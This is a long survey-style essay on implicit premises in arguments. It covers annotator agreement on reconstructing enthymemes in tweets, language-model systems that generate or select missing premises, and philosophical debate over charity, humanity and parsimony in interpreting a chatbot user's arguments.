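The annotators' agreement on whether a tweet contained an enthymeme was 0.516. When they also had to say whether a premise or the conclusion was missing, it fell to 0.453. Different teams worked on different batches of tweets, and their agreement on this more detailed question ranged from 0.218 to 0.753. Pastor and Oostdijk attribute most of this variation to who was on the team, so the overall figure could have been quite different with other annotators.

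The studies measured agreement on different things:

| Study | What people wrote | What the figure covers | Figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boltužić and Šnajder | Premises for 500 pairs of claims | Words shared between annotators | 32% |
| Habernal and colleagues | 1,970 warrants, each with an alternative | Which side a comment takes | 0.58 |
| Singh and colleagues, three formats | 231 warrants | Experts' scores for quality | 0.53 to 0.57 |
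| Singh and colleagues, causal template | 932 causal explanations | Experts' scores for quality | 0.44 |
| Becker and colleagues | Sentences for 719 pairs of statements | Distance in meaning between two annotators' words | 1.97 (lower is closer) |
| Pastor and Oostdijk | Reconstructions of arguments in 1,482 tweets | Whether an enthymeme is present | 0.516 |

None of these figures measures how often two people independently supplied the same premise. Shared words and distance in meaning come closest, but neither is corrected for chance. Two sentences about the same airport will be close in meaning even if they make different claims about it.

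Annotators who agree that a premise is missing can also disagree about what it is. One tweet complains, mostly in capitals, that somebody was caught using false data to recommend Covid vaccines for children, that no further studies are wanted, and that "it's all about SOCIALIST control". One annotator supplied the premise that using false data this way is an outrage and demands action. Another supplied the premise that manipulating data while suppressing scrutiny serves a control agenda instead of public health. A third saw no enthymeme. The first two answers both count as votes for an enthymeme, so they raise the agreement figure, but many people of all political views would accept the first premise, while the second reflects a particular view of public health authorities.

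### Difficult tasks and different readings

Some disagreement arises because the work is tiring and complicated. Most of Pastor and Oostdijk's annotators found more than two hours a day excruciating and said their work got worse after that. While the researchers were still writing the guidelines, one annotator gave streaks of poor answers, often near the end of a set, and the researchers left this person out of the main campaign. In another case, an annotator wrote out a full argument for a tweet and then voted that it contained none. Rest, better tools or more time might remove disagreements like these.

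Unclear instructions cause other disagreements between annotators. Pastor and Oostdijk's guidelines, for instance, did not tell annotators to rewrite rhetorical questions as statements. Some did so and found an argument, while others did not. *Investigating Reasons for Disagreement in Natural Language Inference* (2022), which examines the simpler task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, traces disagreement to uncertainty about what a sentence means, gaps in the guidelines, and the behaviour of annotators.

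Careful readers with clear instructions can still disagree because they understand the text differently. In one tweet, the writer asks with heavy irony whether people may choose both to go without the vaccine and to travel freely. One annotator read this as implying that there is no real choice, on the assumption that a choice requires two workable options. Two others found no enthymeme, and the three could not have settled their disagreement by looking something up.

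The writer of another tweet tells readers to imagine that Bill Gates invested in a maker of monkeypox vaccine, then says that Gates knows in advance which viruses will hit the world. Two of the five votes on this tweet were for an enthymeme. A reader can take the remark about Gates's foreknowledge as a separate comment or as a conclusion drawn from the investment. The second reading needs a suspicious premise, perhaps that people invest in such companies only when they know an outbreak is coming. Pastor and Oostdijk argue that nothing in the text favours either reading, and that the choice depends on whether the reader holds the premise. However, a reader may recognise a conspiracy theory without believing it, and the votes do not distinguish such readers from believers.

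Votes alone don't show whether an annotator who disagrees is tired or interprets the tweet differently. When the other four votes on a tweet were unanimous, one annotator voted against them about twelve times as often as another did. The frequent dissenter might have had a consistent standard of their own or misunderstood the guidelines. The five votes were split on 37% of the tweets. This probably understates how often people would disagree if they worked alone, since for most tweets two of the five votes came from people who had already seen the others' answers.

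If some disagreement reflects real differences in interpretation, a model might learn from it. Pastor and Oostdijk trained one model on the majority's label for each tweet and another on probabilities estimated from the individual votes. On 149 tweets that neither model had seen, the one trained on votes found 70.6% of the enthymemes and the other found 60.8%. Their macro-F1 scores, which go up to 1 and give equal weight to tweets with and without an enthymeme, were 0.676 and 0.647. But the models also had different training objectives, so the votes may not explain the whole gain.

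Most of the advantage disappeared in the follow-up. After the researchers adjusted the probability at which the majority-trained model reported an enthymeme, it scored 0.662, against 0.671 for the model trained on vote shares. A new model that predicted how the five votes would split scored about the same, 0.675, but it predicted the exact split for 23.8% of the tweets, compared with 14.6% for the model trained on vote shares. Modelling the votes therefore did little to help software detect whether a tweet has a gap, but it helped predict where readers would disagree.

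### The missing authors

None of these researchers asked the people who made the original arguments to supply the missing premises. Boltužić and Šnajder acknowledge that they "cannot analyze the genuine implicit premises of the claim's author". Neither their annotators nor the people who wrote the posts had chosen the main claims, so a post's author might have picked a different main claim and accepted different premises. Habernal and colleagues mention in a footnote that a critic could ask the arguer whether house cats really face enemies, but their method does not include this step. Pastor and Oostdijk could not have asked, because the tweets they received had no information identifying who wrote them.

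High agreement among annotators would not make up for this. While Pastor and Oostdijk were developing their guidelines, agreement among three annotators rose from 0.018 on the first set of tweets to 0.454 on the third. In between, the researchers told the annotators to write out the structure of each argument and narrowed the range of content that counted, but the annotators learned nothing new about the people who wrote the tweets.

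The same would be true of the café owner, whose real reason for closing the main street is trade. A hundred annotators might all supply the premise that the traffic endangers the children, and all be wrong about the owner's reasoning. Their agreement would still be useful evidence of what the owner communicated, since a councillor would probably understand the two sentences the same way. Disagreement doesn't prove that every annotator is wrong, because one of the conflicting reconstructions may be what the author had in mind.

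Chittleborough's small set of interviews with student writers, conducted long before these corpora existed, is the closest thing to the missing check. A larger version would be feasible. People wrote the texts that Becker and colleagues used, and the arguments in both studies by Singh and colleagues, at researchers' request. Anyone who commissions new arguments this way could show the writers the premises that annotators supplied and ask which ones they accept.

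## How language models generate missing premises

Researchers trained and tested language models on the warrants that annotators had written. At first the models only had to recognise the right premise, but since 2021 they have also written premises. Several recent systems add software that checks whether the conclusion follows. Researchers have mainly measured success by overlap with a human-written reference, approval from human readers, or entailment.

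### Choosing between two warrants

The pairs of opposed warrants that Habernal and colleagues collected became the Argument Reasoning Comprehension Task (ARCT), a test for language models. The model has to choose the warrant that supports the claim. In one example, the claim is that Google is not a harmful monopoly, and the reason given is that people can choose not to use Google. The right warrant is that other search engines don't redirect to Google, and the wrong one is that they all do.

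In *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments*, Niven and Kao (2019) trained Google's language model BERT on this task. Its best run scored 77%, three points below the average for people without training in reasoning. The researchers doubted that BERT knew enough about the world to do this well, so they trained it again on the warrants alone, without the claims or reasons. It still reached 71% with no argument to complete.

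BERT was relying on the wording of the warrants. In 64% of the questions, for example, only one of the two warrants contained the word "not", and that warrant was correct 61% of the time. Niven and Kao removed such cues by adding a copy of each question with the claim negated and the answer switched. In one copy, the claim is that Google is a harmful monopoly, and the correct warrant is that all other search engines redirect to Google. Each warrant is now correct in one version of the question and wrong in the other, so its wording no longer helps to identify the answer. With these copies added, BERT's best score was 53% and its average was 50%, the same as guessing.

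Newer models score much higher on the original questions. In *Argument Reconstruction as Supervision for Critical Thinking in LLMs*, Ryu, Chu and colleagues (2026) trained a small open model, Qwen3-8B, to choose warrants, and it was right 92% of the time. Two other small Qwen models without this training scored 70% and 72%. The trained model may have learned to reason about warrants, but it may also have learned some of the cues that misled researchers in 2019.

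### Writing the premise

In *Implicit Premise Generation with Discourse-aware Commonsense Knowledge Models*, Chakrabarty, Trivedi and Muresan (2021) used the language model BART to write an argument's unstated premise. They had too few examples of such premises to train a text generator, so they trained BART to fill in the missing middle of about 50,000 short stories. In one story, Alex longs to attend an Ivy League college and ends up getting in, and the missing middle is that Alex applied to Harvard. The researchers then gave BART an argument's reason as the beginning and its claim as the ending, so that it would write the premise as the middle.

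A second version of the system also used commonsense knowledge about motives from another model, PARA-COMET, which predicted what the person in the opening sentence intended. For a sentence about Amy looking through her mother's old scrapbooks, it produced "to find something". These are the motives of people in the text, not of the person who wrote it. In the main street example, PARA-COMET might predict that the children want to get to school, which would not explain why the user wants the street closed.

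The evaluation mainly measured whether readers found the premises plausible. For each of 150 arguments, three crowdworkers judged whether the generated premise was grammatical, relevant and sensible, and whether it completed the argument. A majority accepted 56% to 66% of the premises, depending on the dataset, compared with 38% to 50% for the version without guesses about motives. The crowdworkers' agreement was 0.56. A premise can be plausible without making the argument valid. For the argument that vaccination should be mandatory for all children because vaccinations save lives, the system wrote, "Vaccinations are the best way to prevent childhood diseases." A person could believe that and still want to leave the choice to parents.

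In *Mind the Gap*, Stahl, Chen and colleagues (2023) deleted sentences from essays by learners of English and trained BART to regenerate them, so that they could compare the model's sentences with the writers' own. In an essay about banning smoking in restaurants, for example, the deleted sentence was "Smoking is not healthy to anyone." They measured success by word overlap with the original. On average, the best model's sentences contained about 22% of the original words and 5% of the original pairs of neighbouring words, though some of the other wording may have paraphrased the original.

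The deleted sentences expressed points the students really made, but the students had made them explicitly. Stahl and colleagues chose sentences that were central to the essay and whose removal lowered its estimated quality, whereas people often omit a premise because readers don't need it stated. More than a third of the deleted sentences were claims rather than premises. Pastor and Oostdijk object that deleting a sentence does not produce a naturally occurring enthymeme. A model could therefore become good at restoring deleted sentences and still be poor at guessing what people leave unsaid.

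*MISSCI* (Glockner, Hou and colleagues, 2024) had models write the false premise that leads from a scientific study to a health claim that misrepresents it. For example, the claim that hydroxychloroquine cures Covid-19 is based on a study that found chloroquine reduced coronavirus infection, but the study used cell cultures and a different coronavirus. One false premise linking the study to the claim is that a drug that works in cells will also work in patients.

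The researchers compared each premise with a human reference using METEOR, a measure with a maximum score of 1. GPT-4 scored 0.24, and a program that repeated the health claim scored 0.18. But when the researchers judged a sample of GPT-4's premises by hand, they estimated that 67% to 87% could bridge the gap, depending on the prompt. Many premises that scored poorly were acceptable alternatives to the reference. GPT-4 is now an old model, but a stronger one would have the same problem with this measure, because more than one premise can usually fill a gap well.

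Glockner and colleagues add that the person making the claim may not hold the reconstructed premise. For example, they may have skimmed the study and missed that it used cell cultures, a fact that would have made them doubt the claim. A reply disputing the premise that cells respond like patients would then correct an assumption they never made.

### Checking premises with logic

Feng and Hunter (2026), in *Making Implicit Premises Explicit in Logical Understanding of Enthymemes*, used entailment as the test. Their system, published in March, works in four steps:

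1. The language model DeepSeek v3.2 receives a reason and a claim and writes one, two or three short statements that lead from the reason to the claim. Feng and Hunter call these statements "helpful". The model also writes "unhelpful" statements, which lead from the same reason to something neutral towards the claim or incompatible with it.
2. A parser turns each sentence into a graph that shows who does what to whom. Another program turns the graph into a logical formula. The graphs leave out tense and articles, and do not distinguish singular from plural.
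3. The system compares the parts of the claim with the parts of the premises. If two parts are similar enough in meaning, it replaces both with the same letter. If another model finds that they contradict each other, one becomes the negation of the other.
4. A solver, which is a program that searches for a way to make a set of formulas true together, tests whether the premises can be true while the claim is false. If they can't, the premises entail the claim.

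Feng and Hunter illustrate this with the premise "A tiger is walking in the cage" and the claim "A tiger is moving." The parser produces these formulas, where "arg0" marks whoever performs an action:

- Premise: arg0(walk, tiger) ∧ location(walk, cage)
- Claim: arg0(move, tiger)

The phrases for the walking tiger and the moving tiger have a similarity of 0.85, above the threshold of 0.6, so both become x₁. The location becomes x₂. The solver tests x₁ ∧ x₂ ∧ ¬x₁, which cannot be true, so the claim follows. If the claim is instead "The tiger is sleeping in the cage", the system finds a contradiction between walking and sleeping, and another between the two locations, even though both sentences place the tiger in the cage.

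The same procedure could go wrong on the main street argument. Suppose DeepSeek wrote, "Cars endanger crossing children. Closed streets protect children. Cities should protect children." These statements mention cars, closed streets and something cities should do, so the system might find a match for every part of the claim that the city should close the main street to cars. The solver would then report entailment, although a reader could accept all three statements and still prefer a crossing guard. The formulas don't distinguish between matching every part of a claim and implying it. For example, "The boy wants to go" becomes a formula that includes "the boy goes", so under these rules wanting to go entails going.

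Feng and Hunter tested the system on ARCT and on ANLI, a set of short stories with missing middles. In one story, Jane teaches piano but spends the morning drinking coffee and reading. The helpful premise is that none of her students had a lesson that day, and the unhelpful one is that two of them were early. For 250 items from each dataset, the table gives the percentage in which the system correctly reported that the claim or the story's ending followed.

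| Added premises | ANLI | ARCT |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.6% | 27.6% |
| The dataset's own helpful premise | 52.0% | 29.2% |
| One generated step | 62.4% | 48.0% |
| Two generated steps | 66.0% | 49.6% |
| Three generated steps | 71.6% | 56.0% |

The top row casts doubt on the test, because the ARCT arguments are supposed to need a warrant, yet the system found that 27.6% of the claims followed without one. Adding the human-written warrant, which other people had checked, raised this figure by less than two percentage points. The generated premises raised it much more, but perhaps partly because they are longer. If the formulas contain no negation, the solver reports entailment whenever each part of the claim matches some part of the premises, and a longer chain of premises has more parts to match.

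Length alone cannot explain the results, because the unhelpful chains were equally long and the system could partly distinguish them from the helpful ones. For ARCT, the best F1 score on the entailment items rose from 0.21 with the dataset's premises to 0.58 with three generated steps. On the items without entailment, it rose from 0.67 to 0.72. F1 has a maximum of 1 and penalizes both missed and false reports. Feng and Hunter report the best result over many threshold settings, so the system would probably do somewhat worse on new arguments.

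Calling a premise "helpful" means that it connects the stated reason to the claim, not that the arguer relied on it. In one ARCT item, someone argues that because comments add a lot to an article and are something to look forward to, comment sections have not failed. The helpful premise is "Comments sections are a welcome distraction from my work," but the stated reason does not mention work. A chatbot that attributed this premise to the arguer would be assuming that they have a job and habitually read comments while working.

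### Argument graphs and rival completions

An argument graph is a diagram in which arrows show which statements support or attack others. Feng and Hunter applied their method to these arrows in *Identifying Implicit Premises for Logical Reconstruction of Argument Graphs* (August 2026). They told DeepSeek whether one statement supported or attacked another, and it then wrote a chain of premises to establish that relation. They counted an attempt as successful if the solver recovered the relation from the formulas.

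The system classified 420 pairs of statements as support, attack or neither. It was correct on 43% of them with no added premises, 51% with one premise and 55.5% with four, its best result. Guessing would give 33%. Because the model already had the correct answers when it wrote the premises, these figures do not show that it could work out the relations by itself.

In one pair, the claim is that landfills are a bad way to handle trash, and the reason is that they produce a lot of odour. When the researchers asked for one premise, the model wrote that odour is a negative environmental impact. The longer chain goes from odour to poor decomposition, then to harmful gases, polluted air, damage to human health and inadequate waste management. Each step makes the argument look more complete but adds a belief that the arguer may not have. Someone who lives near a landfill and just hates the smell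 would accept the single premise but might reject most of the chain.

The March system could also leave a choice between two premises unresolved. It tested each one separately, so if both or neither entailed the claim, the result was a tie. Feng and Bikakis (2026), in *Pairwise Logical Selection of Enthymeme Completions under Semantic-Link Uncertainty*, found that this happened for 87% of the ARCT questions. Their own method, also from August, gives each candidate a score for "logical resistance" and chooses the candidate with the lower score:

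resistance = (extra conflict if the claim must be true ÷ maximum conflict) − share of the claim already supported

In a simple case with one premise and one claim, the score is −1 if the premise supports the claim and 1 if it contradicts the claim. Real sentences have many parts, and it is unclear which parts of the premise and the claim correspond, so the system averages the scores from 100 random combinations of possible links.

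This reduced ties on ARCT to 7%, and the method chose the right warrant 51% of the time. It often broke ties in favour of the wrong warrant, so if each tie counts as half a correct answer, the score rose only from 51% to 54%, and guessing gives 50%. A classifier that estimated whether one sentence followed from the other, without using formulas, scored 70%. It also did better on the other four tasks, two of which involved a missing claim instead of a missing premise. The logical method records how it reached each choice, which helps a person find errors, but it currently makes more errors than the classifier.

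### Reconstructing whole arguments

Other systems take a full passage, identify its premises and conclusion, and then add any premises that seem to be missing. In *An LLM-Based System for Argument Mining*, Pirozelli, Rocha and colleagues (2026) do this with a series of prompts to OpenAI models. They tested the system on 42 short arguments from a textbook. Two annotators rated its implicit premises from 1 to 3, based on whether they were adequate, missing or redundant. The average rating was 2.86, and the annotators agreed 95% of the time.

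That score from human readers is high, but it measures whether the premises suit the text. One textbook argument is that a teacher will have to pass every student, because students who fail would leave and the college's board doesn't want to lose their fees. The system added that the board will take measures to prevent failures, "for example, by instructing or pressuring staff to pass them". This connects the reason to the conclusion, but it is also an accusation against the board, and the arguer may have meant only that the teacher knows what the board would prefer.

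*ReviewScore* (2025), a study of criticisms in peer reviews, tests whether a reconstructed argument's premises entail its conclusion and, separately, whether the reconstruction is faithful, meaning that it represents the original argument accurately. A language model writes out the premises and conclusion, and a solver checks a logical translation of them for validity. If the argument is valid, another model judges whether it is faithful. A reconstruction that fails either test is revised, for up to ten rounds in all. Every reconstruction ended up valid, and human annotators rated their faithfulness 4.5 out of 5 on average.

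The method did worse on other kinds of argument. When Ryu and colleagues applied it to material such as newspaper debates, it turned 81% of the inductive arguments into deductive ones. In 44% of reconstructions it misrepresented a premise, sometimes by making it too general, which is the danger Govier saw in general premises. In their example, the original argument relies on the claim that "this medicine" reduces cold symptoms, but the reconstructed premise is that all medicines do.

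Ryu and colleagues' new version avoids some of this by adding the associated conditional, "If these premises are true, then the conclusion is true", to arguments that are not deductive. This makes any such argument valid, so the fact that every reconstruction was again valid is little evidence that the system found the right premises. The faithfulness results are more informative. In direct comparisons judged by a language model, the older method beat the new one only 21% of the time, excluding ties. The new version also checks faithfulness in more detail and removes unused premises, so the improvement cannot be attributed to the conditional alone.

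GPT-5.2 with a simple prompt produced valid reconstructions only 81% of the time, yet it won 49% of its faithfulness comparisons with the new system. A reconstruction can therefore have either property without the other. A human expert who checked 120 of the model's faithfulness judgments agreed with 89% of them. But both the expert and the model were comparing a reconstruction with a text, which couldn't show what the arguer believed about anything the text left open. About 41% of the premises in the resulting dataset were implicit, or roughly three per argument.

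### A premise that passes every test

In the main street example, the café owner's real reason is trade. Suppose a model adds the premise "Traffic on the main street endangers children who cross it, and the city should close to cars any street whose traffic endangers children," and an annotator has written the reference "Traffic on the main street endangers children."

The model's premise contains all seven words of the reference, so it gets the highest possible score for the share of reference words included. Most readers would probably find it plausible. Together with the fact that children cross the street, it entails that the city should close the street to cars. But the owner thinks the children are safe and so rejects the premise.

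| Premise | Reference words it contains | Plausible to readers? | Does the claim follow? | Does the owner believe it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model's premise about danger | 7 of 7 | Probably | Yes | No |
| "Closing the street would bring customers to the café." | 2 of 7 | Probably not | No | Yes |

The owner's real premise does badly on every test. It shares only "the" and "street" with the reference, readers would wonder what it has to do with schoolchildren, and it does not make the argument valid. Training a model to do well on these tests would therefore train it to avoid the premise this user actually holds. Even a parent worried about the traffic might reject the model's premise, because it covers every dangerous street.

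### The pull of the common premise

A language model learns largely by predicting the next words in a huge amount of text. When it continues from a reason and a claim, it assigns higher probability to wording that often appeared in similar places. The software running the model may then favour the most probable wording. For instance, Chakrabarty and colleagues used beam search, which keeps a few of the most probable versions of a sentence as the model writes it, then outputs the highest-scoring one.

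None of these studies measured how common each generated premise was in the training text, so the evidence that models favour common premises is indirect. Niven and Kao showed that BERT could choose a warrant from patterns in its training examples without using the argument itself. One argument in Chakrabarty and colleagues' study was that colleges need humanities programmes because understanding other cultures matters more than ever. The model without guesses about motives wrote, "The humanities are the most important subjects in college." This premise would fit almost any defence of the humanities and leaves out the reason about other cultures. With the added guess "to learn more", the system wrote about misinformation concerning other cultures, which is closer to the stated reason. So extra information can counteract the tendency towards common premises, at least when it is relevant.

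Suppose that of every 100 people who write the two sentences about the main street, 70 are thinking of danger, 20 of exhaust fumes and 10 of trade. A model that always supplies the premise about danger is right for 70 people. A model that picks premises at random in the same proportions is right for 54 on average, since 0.7² + 0.2² + 0.1² = 0.54. The most common premise is therefore the best guess if a model has to guess. But the first model is wrong about everyone who is thinking of fumes or trade, however many times they ask, while the second is sometimes right about them.

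Real training text would probably make this worse for the café owner. People who worry about children and traffic say so in public, where a model can learn from it, but people with a private interest in the outcome often leave it out of their arguments. Their reasons are therefore rarer in text than in life. So are reasons that people find embarrassing, or that are so obvious within a small community that nobody there writes them down. People who reach a popular conclusion for unusual reasons are also easy to misread, because their conclusion makes them look like everyone else who shares it.

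A more capable model could write a better argument for closing the street, but the two sentences would still fit both the parent and the owner. Running a model several times can produce different candidate premises. Pirozelli and colleagues noticed that their reconstructions varied considerably between runs, and they suggest generating several and keeping the most coherent. This might well improve the argument, but it would not help the owner, because a premise about café customers would be the least coherent candidate.

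## Choosing one premise by charity, accuracy or economy

A model that has generated several candidate premises must choose one. *The Problem of Missing Premises* describes three aims an analyst may have in making this choice: to be fair to the arguer, to be accurate about what the arguer thinks, and to keep the analysis simple. These aims can require different premises. Under the best-known rule, the principle of charity, an interpreter should prefer a reading on which the speaker is reasonable or the argument is good. But the arguer may reject the premise that would most improve the argument.

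### Two principles with one name

Philosophers of language and argument analysts both use a principle of charity, but to solve different problems. Govier's chapter *A New Approach to Charity* (1987) traces the term to Neil Wilson, who proposed in 1959 that a translator should take a name to refer to whatever makes the largest number of the speaker's statements true. W. V. O. Quine applied the idea to translating a wholly unfamiliar language, arguing that if a translation has people asserting something absurd, the translator has probably made a mistake. Donald Davidson thought that we cannot understand other people at all unless we count them "right in most matters".

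Lewiński (2012), in *The Paradox of Charity*, explains Davidson's reasoning with an example. An English speaker who knows no German notices that Kurt accepts the sentence "Es regnet" when it is raining near him. The listener knows neither what the sentence means nor what Kurt believes, and needs one to work out the other. The listener can infer that the sentence means "It's raining" by assuming that Kurt is usually right about the weather. Kurt may sometimes be wrong, but the listener can recognise this only after understanding much of what he says.

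Argument analysts have a smaller problem, because they already share a language with the arguer and can understand a passage without reading it charitably. In his 1976 textbook *Reasoning*, Michael Scriven advised them to look for the best possible interpretation of a passage instead of the worst. He gave an ethical reason, that critics should be fair, and a practical one, that an arguer can easily repair a weak version of the argument and so escape the criticism.

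Davidson's principle helps to explain why a reader takes the user in the main street example to be talking about cars and children, but it doesn't show that the reader must choose the strongest missing premise. One reader might add a premise about danger and another a premise about trade, and both would still understand the user's sentences and treat the user as right about most things.

### How much charity

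Govier borrows a scale of charity from Paul Thagard and Richard Nisbett. Its mildest rule is not to assume in advance that people are irrational, and its most extreme is never to interpret them as irrational. Govier accepts the scale up to its middle rule, that an interpreter should call people irrational only with an account, backed by evidence, of what they are doing instead of reasoning well. She calls this moderate charity, and anything more demanding strong charity.

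In argument analysis, strong charity lets an analyst add, delete and reword premises to make the argument as good as possible. Under moderate charity, the analyst first interprets the argument using its wording, its context and background knowledge about the arguer. If these support several readings equally, the analyst chooses the one that gives the most plausible argument.

Govier applies moderate charity to a statement by the president of Atomic Energy of Canada that reactor waste could be "safely" buried in deep vaults. He might have meant that burial poses no risk, or only a small and acceptable one. His words fit both readings, so she chooses the more modest claim, which is more likely to be true. She treats an imaginary letter to a newspaper differently. Its writer says that Calgary is an unfriendly city because the people at the zoo were unfriendly. The word "because" marks this as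 an argument, though a hasty one. Adding the premise that zoo visitors are a fair sample of the population would improve the argument, but nothing in the letter suggests that the writer believes this.

Govier objects to strong charity mainly because interpreters judge what is true or sensible by their own standards. If they must find other people sensible, they will tend to find that other people agree with them. She cites a passage in which Hegel says that a moving thing is both here and not here at the same moment. A translator could remove the contradiction, but the translation would be wrong, because Hegel meant that motion is contradictory. In *The Problem of Missing Premises* she compares a reconstructed argument to a portrait, whose beauty does not show that it looks like the sitter.

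Jonathan Adler defended a more generous policy on the grounds that arguments help people find the truth. He argued that the strongest version of an argument tests its line of reasoning most severely. Govier replies that an analyst who changes the premises learns whether the conclusion follows from the new premises, which is a different question. She also asks why anyone interested only in the conclusion would need to interpret another person's premises.

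Both have a point, and which one a chatbot should follow depends on what the user wants. If a user asks whether the city should close the street, they need the best case for closing it, whoever thought of it. But if they ask what is wrong with their own argument, they need a response to that argument, because a chatbot that silently repairs it will hide the flaw.

Moderate charity leaves some choices open. Govier admits that the evidence rarely supports two readings equally. She also asks which argument is more plausible if one has acceptable premises but poor reasoning and the other has good reasoning but an unacceptable premise. Interpreters often face this choice when a premise is missing. As stated, the main street argument has a believable premise but a weak inference. Adding the general rule about school routes makes the inference valid, but the rule is hard to believe.

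### Reasonable from whose position?

The philosopher Richard Grandy proposed a principle of humanity, under which an interpreter considers what would be reasonable for someone in the speaker's position. Someone with different experiences or information may reasonably believe something the interpreter thinks is false. Govier gives the example of a people who perform a ceremony to bring rain. An observer can see that the ceremony rarely works and still have good evidence that the people believe in it. To attribute the belief to them, the observer has to see how it fits the rest of their culture but doesn't have to share the belief.

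In *Charity for Moral Reasons?*, Stevens (2021) defends a similar rule, that an interpreter should assume the other person has adequate reasons from their own point of view and that this point of view has some merit. Stevens argues that anyone who starts an argument presents themselves as willing to take the other person's reasons seriously. If they then make too little effort to understand those reasons, they deceive the other person and treat them as an inferior. Misreading someone can also deprive them of a say in a decision that affects them.

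These arguments do not support strong charity. Stevens uses the term "toxic charity" for replacing someone's reasons with ones the interpreter prefers. This implies that the original reasons were not worth considering, and she thinks it can be as humiliating as making no effort.

Lewiński considers it methodologically suspect to search for what an arguer "really" means, because only the arguer has access to their thoughts. He prefers to work with people's public commitments. Stevens replies that the search is difficult but legitimate. She admits that nobody can fully take up another person's viewpoint, so she wants interpreters to let the other person correct them where possible.

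Stevens also says that an interpreter should try to understand the reasons a person is trying to give, not speculate about why they really hold the view. The café owner offers the children's safety as a reason but is motivated by trade. Under Stevens's rule, a model should respond to the reason about the children even if it knows about the café. Replying that the owner only wants customers would be presumptuous, since another café owner might write the same words out of real concern for the children.

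### Charity in a dispute

A reading that favours one person can disadvantage another. In Lewiński's example, a student says the weekend wasn't bad because "some of us" got tickets to a sold-out concert, and a friend doubts it. The student's claim is easy to defend if "some" can mean just one person, as it can in strict logic, but easier for the friend to attack if it means at least three, as it suggests in ordinary conversation. An analyst who has to choose one meaning cannot give both of them the more favourable reading, a problem Lewiński calls the paradox of charity.

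He also shows that "the strongest interpretation" is ambiguous, because the interpretation that makes a premise easiest to prove may make the whole argument worse. Suppose someone says, "Don't trust him, he's a liar." If "liar" means a person who has lied once, the premise is easy to prove but gives little reason for distrust. If it means a habitual liar, the argument is much better, but the speaker has far more to prove.

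Lewiński's solution is to reserve charity for analysts and for cases where nothing else resolves the doubt. The analyst should favour the person defending a claim in constructive discussions and the person attacking it in critical ones. He does not require the disputants to be charitable, because a debate tests a claim better if each side looks for weaknesses. Stevens accepts this for opponents of roughly equal skill who care more about the truth than about winning, but she argues that it works badly when one of them is less articulate or less free to be assertive.

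The paradox can arise when a user asks a chatbot to judge a disagreement. Suppose the main street user reports that a shopkeeper opposes the closure because deliveries would stop. The user wrote only that the city should close the street to cars, which could mean all day or just when children walk to and from school. If the model assumes the shorter closure, the user's proposal is easier to defend and the shopkeeper seems to have misunderstood it. If the model assumes an all-day closure, the shopkeeper has a serious objection. The model cannot ask the shopkeeper which proposal they heard.

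### Parsimony before charity

Fabio Paglieri and John Woods argue that people choose a missing premise to save mental effort. Paglieri's *No More Charity, Please!* (2007) starts from the fact that people have limited time, attention and memory. Speakers leave premises out because stating them takes effort, and listeners fill the gap with whatever comes to mind most easily. He calls this tendency parsimony. In *Enthymematic parsimony* (2011), Paglieri and Woods argue that listeners interpret speakers as they do because they want useful information for a reasonable effort, not because of a cooperative instinct. Some versions of charity are compatible with this view, but only if parsimony explains why people follow them.

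The easiest premise to think of is often logically stronger than the argument needs. Paglieri takes an example from Hitchcock in which someone argues that all monkeys are mammals because all monkeys are primates. The weakest premise that makes this argument valid is "Either not all monkeys are primates or all monkeys are mammals", which is equivalent to the associated conditional (if the stated premise is true, so is the conclusion). Paglieri expects people to supply "All primates are mammals" instead, because they have used that pattern of reasoning many times.

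The easiest premise to supply may be false. Paglieri imagines the argument that *Psittacula krameri* is short-lived because all butterflies are. A reader will assume that *Psittacula krameri* is a butterfly, although it is a parrot. The reader can supply this premise without knowing anything about the species, because the argument follows the familiar pattern of applying a general rule to a case. Paglieri presents this account as a hypothesis and suggests that psychologists could test it by looking for cases where a familiar pattern leads people to supply the wrong premise.

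He also points out that a speaker may have forgotten the missing steps. Someone who once studied how pollution affects the climate may still say that pollution changes it, but be unable to reconstruct the reasons that convinced them. If a model adds a detailed causal explanation, it may credit this person with beliefs they don't currently have.

In a 2010 conference paper, *Enthymemes*, Paglieri and Woods go further and argue that listeners do not reconstruct anything. On their account, "Socrates is a man, so he is mortal" already expresses the full argument, and any competent speaker understands it immediately. But they limit this claim to arguments that a listener can understand just by knowing the language. They exclude the argument that Eveline won't drive to Calgary because it is raining, since the listener has to know that she is afraid of driving in the rain. The main street argument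 is more like the one about Eveline, because its missing premise depends on facts about the street and the writer. The meaning of such arguments is not always obvious, since the people who annotated tweets for Pastor and Oostdijk often disagreed about them.

Parsimony is a plausible account of what hurried people do, but it is less convincing as advice for a chatbot. Paglieri argues that accepting occasional misreadings may be better than making the effort to avoid them. A human listener who saves that effort also risks being misinformed, but when a chatbot misreads a user, the user bears most of the consequences.

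A typical language model does about as much computation to produce a common word as a rare one, so using a familiar premise does not save computation in the way Paglieri describes people saving effort. But the model still tends to produce common premises, so the result can be the same.

### What each rule selects

The rules give these results for the main street argument:

| Rule | What the interpreter asks | Premise it selects |
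|---|---|---|
| Davidson's charity | What must the words mean if this speaker is right about most things? | None in particular |
| Strong charity | What would make this the best argument? | The traffic puts the children at serious risk, only a closure would remove it, and their safety is worth the inconvenience to drivers. |
| Moderate charity | What do the words and context support, and which reading is more plausible if there is a tie? | The traffic puts the children at some risk, which counts in favour of closing the street. |
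| Humanity | What would be reasonable for someone in this position? | A premise about danger for the parent, and perhaps one about trade for the café owner |
| Parsimony | What comes to mind most easily? | Cars are dangerous to children. |

Strong charity gives the most persuasive argument but attributes the most to the user. The parent might accept that the traffic is dangerous without knowing whether a crossing guard would be enough. Moderate charity leaves that question open, so the argument is weaker. Parsimony leaves out the step from danger to closure.

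The model could select the owner's real premise only by applying the principle of humanity, and only if it knew about the café. If it has only the two sentences, it has to imagine a typical person who would write them, which leads it back to the premise about danger.

### Does charity attribute the model's values to users?

Govier's warning suggests an argument about language models:

1. Charity selects the premise that the interpreter finds reasonable.
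2. What a model treats as reasonable comes from its training.
3. Therefore, a charitable model tends to attribute its own values to users.

A model's "values" here are the standards it applies when it judges claims and arguments, whether or not it has anything like human convictions.

The best reply to the claim that charity selects what the interpreter finds reasonable is that this is true only of strong charity. Under moderate charity, the interpreter's judgment only breaks ties, and under the principle of humanity, the interpreter considers the speaker's position. A model has also learned from text by people with many outlooks, so it may be able to describe what a devout or libertarian user would find reasonable without applying those standards itself. This reply is strongest when the user has written a lot. A two-sentence message contains so little evidence that ties are common, and the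 interpreter's judgment then decides much of the result even under moderate charity.

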